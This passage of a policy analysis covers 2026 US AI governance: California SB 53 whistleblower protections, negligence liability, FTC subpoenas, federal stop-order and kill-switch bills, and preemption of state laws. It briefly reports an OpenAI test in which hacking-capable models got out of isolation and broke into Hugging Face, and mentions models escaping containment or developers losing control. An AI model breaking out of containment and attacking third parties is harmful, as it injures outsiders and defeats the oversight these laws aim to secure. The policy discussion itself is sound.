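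Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law. Few laws cover AI, so a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any. California's SB 53 therefore also protects an employee who reports something they reasonably believe shows that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish the employee for the report or use a contract to forbid it. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

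The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not be protected. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the law does not protect them if they go to a journalist. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill, although outside contractors do some of the testing that exposes dangers. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It protects contractors as well as staff, and has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

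In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one who believed they had been "fired for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. That is one side's account. Under California's law, the case would depend on what the three had reported, to whom, and whether their jobs included managing the relevant risks. Employees who are unsure about any of these points have a strong reason not to report their concerns.

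### Suing for harm

A fine goes to the state, whereas liability makes a company compensate the people it harmed. One great advantage of liability over detailed rules is that legislators do not have to know in advance which precautions a developer should take, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out for itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal scheme, holds that liability for severe harm "is what would give the other obligations consequences". It adds that the scheme states this only as a principle and still needs a workable standard.

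The break-in at Hugging Face, which has led to a lawsuit, shows how much work that leaves. Under the usual American rules on negligence, a victim has to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The developer owed the victim reasonable care. OpenAI had no contract with Hugging Face covering the test, but a company that tests hacking tools can foresee harm to strangers if the tools get out.
- **Breach.** The developer fell short of that care. OpenAI's own technical report on the warning signs it missed would be useful evidence here.
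- **Causation.** The carelessness led to the harm. This looks fairly easy if better isolation would have kept the models off the internet.
- **Damage.** The victim suffered a loss that the law recognises. Many courts do not compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so a company that had to pay for an investigation but lost no property might recover little.

Laws against hacking do not fill the gap, because they generally require the intruder to act intentionally, and OpenAI did not mean its models to attack anyone. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act, a House bill, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability applied without proof of carelessness, the victim of a similar break-in would have to show only that the model carried it out and what losses it caused.

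Liability is weakest for the worst disasters, when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. US government agencies value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. An attack that killed 10,000 people would therefore do over $100 billion of harm, more than twice the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to cover such risks.

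Some bills would also shield particular parties from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July 2026, would protect the licensed organisations that check developers' safety work. Victims of a catastrophe could sue such an organisation only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it would also remove much of a checker's reason to be thorough. Those provisions give developers no matching immunity.

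A state can also go to court to prevent harm. In September 2026 Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Florida won, it would have something close to a stop order without any statute on frontier AI.

### When a safety promise deceives customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act without a new law, because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and the agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. A developer that advertised round-the-clock monitoring of its agents but switched it off at weekends could be violating the ban even if it had never signed a pledge.

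In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiry gives officials access to internal documents that California's disclosure law would not have brought them, though it is not a finding that either company did anything wrong.

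The agency's usual remedy is slow because it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order that forbids the practice and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. The ban on deception also does not cover a developer that takes great risks but makes no promises. The ban on unfair practices might, because it covers conduct that causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. But people injured by an escaped model may not be consumers of the developer's products.

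### Stop orders in the federal bills

Fines and lawsuits mostly come after the harm, so several federal proposals would let the government intervene beforehand if a model could help kill thousands of people. By early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills that would authorize the government to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, is a licensing bill. The others are the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Senate negotiators and Anthropic have drafted alternatives.

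| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | State laws on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | At once, for 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Overridden in July; the November revision spares stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Government tests and safety standards; serious and immediate danger in an emergency | Emergency power almost immediately after enactment; most other rules after 18 months | Stay in force |
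| Senate draft | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Not settled | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | Once the court has heard the case | Overridden, with a ban on state stop orders |

Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July text, which the revision may change, is still the most detailed account of how an American stop order could work. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the steps.

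If an approved verification organisation decides that a model poses an imminent (present or impending) catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without either if the danger is too urgent. That order lasts 45 days. To continue it, the Secretary must publish reasons in a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding. If both orders ran their full length, the model would be unavailable for 135 days before the first renewal.

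The bill allows the Secretary to restrict particular users, purposes or means of access instead of banning a model completely, so an order might block biology questions and leave the rest of a chatbot running. An order would normally extend to altered copies of the model, so a developer could not evade it with a little fine-tuning. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

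Like the state laws, the July bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not use this power against a highly capable model below that threshold. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but, according to the summary, not lower it.

The draft SAFE AI Act relies more on the government's own knowledge. Hashim and colleagues explain that federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the public or company staff could use them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A federal testing institute could also limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require people to stay in charge of AI research. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the danger that AI systems will improve their successors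 faster than anyone can check them.

This design addresses the complaint that companies write their own rules and assess their own work. Its main drawback is the delay before it takes effect. If the bill became law in March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. The Secretary would have the emergency power much sooner, but until then would have to use it without the evaluators and standards that are supposed to inform it.

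Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan reports, citing a Reuters account based on unnamed sources, that the bill would also let the government block certain models and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who would run the tests. In October they were reportedly far from a deal.

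Unlike a duty to follow a framework, a duty of care would let a court find that a developer had done less than a careful company would, even if the developer had perfectly followed a lax framework it wrote itself. That would close the largest loophole in SB 53, but developers would learn exactly what the duty requires only as courts decided cases.

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by bringing a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would make it very hard to block a dangerous model. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public.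 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Judges normally weigh both kinds of harm when deciding whether to issue an injunction.

Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, since the administration took two of its models off the market in June 2026 and had earlier barred federal agencies from using its products. A court would also make it harder for a president to punish one developer and favour another. But the company would benefit commercially from a rule that makes its models hard to stop, and its draft requires the most proof in the cases where waiting could do the most damage. The July FRONTIER Act protects developers in a better way, by letting the Secretary act first and then requiring the Secretary to justify the order quickly. Hashim says Anthropic's draft is better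 than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic has said it will revise at least the part on state laws.

An order is useful only if the company can carry it out. A separate bipartisan House bill would require large developers to keep the technical means to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut a model down completely. The Office of Congressman Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* puts the maximum fine for defying a shutdown order at $20 million a day. The $50 billion company takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still profit from keeping a popular model running. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty for executives and others who wilfully disobey therefore matters more than the size of its fines.

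None of these bills was close to becoming law in December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### What would happen to the state laws

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. Developers generally want preemption because it would replace three or more sets of duties with one. The case for it is strongest for paperwork, such as the separate incident reports that California, New York and Illinois will require from 2027.

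The federal proposals of summer 2026 went well beyond that. In June, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state law made it worse than no law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft seven weeks later and had a narrower override, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would still have stopped states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could have kept their general laws, protections for children and rules for the people and companies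 that use AI.

For some duties, the exchange would have favoured safety. The July bill would have required a report whenever someone stole a frontier model's weights or a developer lost control of a model, while the state laws require one only if someone is injured. It would also have set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 lacks. In return, states would have lost the power to strengthen their own rules if the federal ones proved too weak or if federal officials did not enforce them.

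The July bill partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general opt in to enforcement. They could sue developers for fines, but not while the US attorney general had a case over the same violation. If the federal government sued second, the state's case would pause. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore take over a state's lawsuit and settle it cheaply.

Anthropic's draft would go further than the July bill by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin believes this could leave courts with less power over frontier models than they have now. Hashim adds that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could tighten the rules once the states had lost that power.

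By December the trend had reversed. The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as a minimum on which states can build. Developers would still face overlapping duties unless states accepted the federal scheme in place of their own.

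### When a stop order becomes a licence

A law that gives officials only a stop order can still make developers wait for permission if it requires a test before release. If the SAFE AI Act let a developer release its model only after federal evaluators had finished their work, a shortage of evaluators would keep the model off the market without any official deciding to block it. The developer would then need the government's cooperation for every release, as it would under a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement is only as effective as the testing institute's capacity allows, and the institute would need enough staff to keep pace with every frontier release. A firm deadline for the tests would keep a staff shortage from blocking a release, and the Secretary could still issue an emergency order if the tests later revealed a danger.

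A stop order can also become a licence because companies fear it. If a model earns $50 million a day, a 45-day order would cost its developer $2.25 billion. If the company sees a 10 percent chance of such an order, the expected loss is $225 million. Waiting three days for an official to say there is no objection costs only $150 million, so a sensible company waits, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

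That 10 percent figure depends largely on the law. Published criteria let a company predict whether its model is at risk, and requiring officials to give reasons makes arbitrary orders harder to defend. The July FRONTIER Act includes some of both. It would also make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. They could not use export controls for that purpose, as they may have done in June, though they could still try to justify such controls on other grounds.

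Strict safeguards also make it harder to stop a truly dangerous model. A developer could publish a model's weights on the day it announces the model, and after that no order can bring them back. The July bill would let developers publish their transparency report as late as the day of release. The Secretary could therefore act in time only if a verification organisation, an employee or the company itself gave an earlier warning. A duty to give the government a few weeks' notice before publishing the weights of a highly capable model would provide that warning. It would still fall short of a licence as long as officials could extend the wait only by issuing a reasoned order that a court could review.
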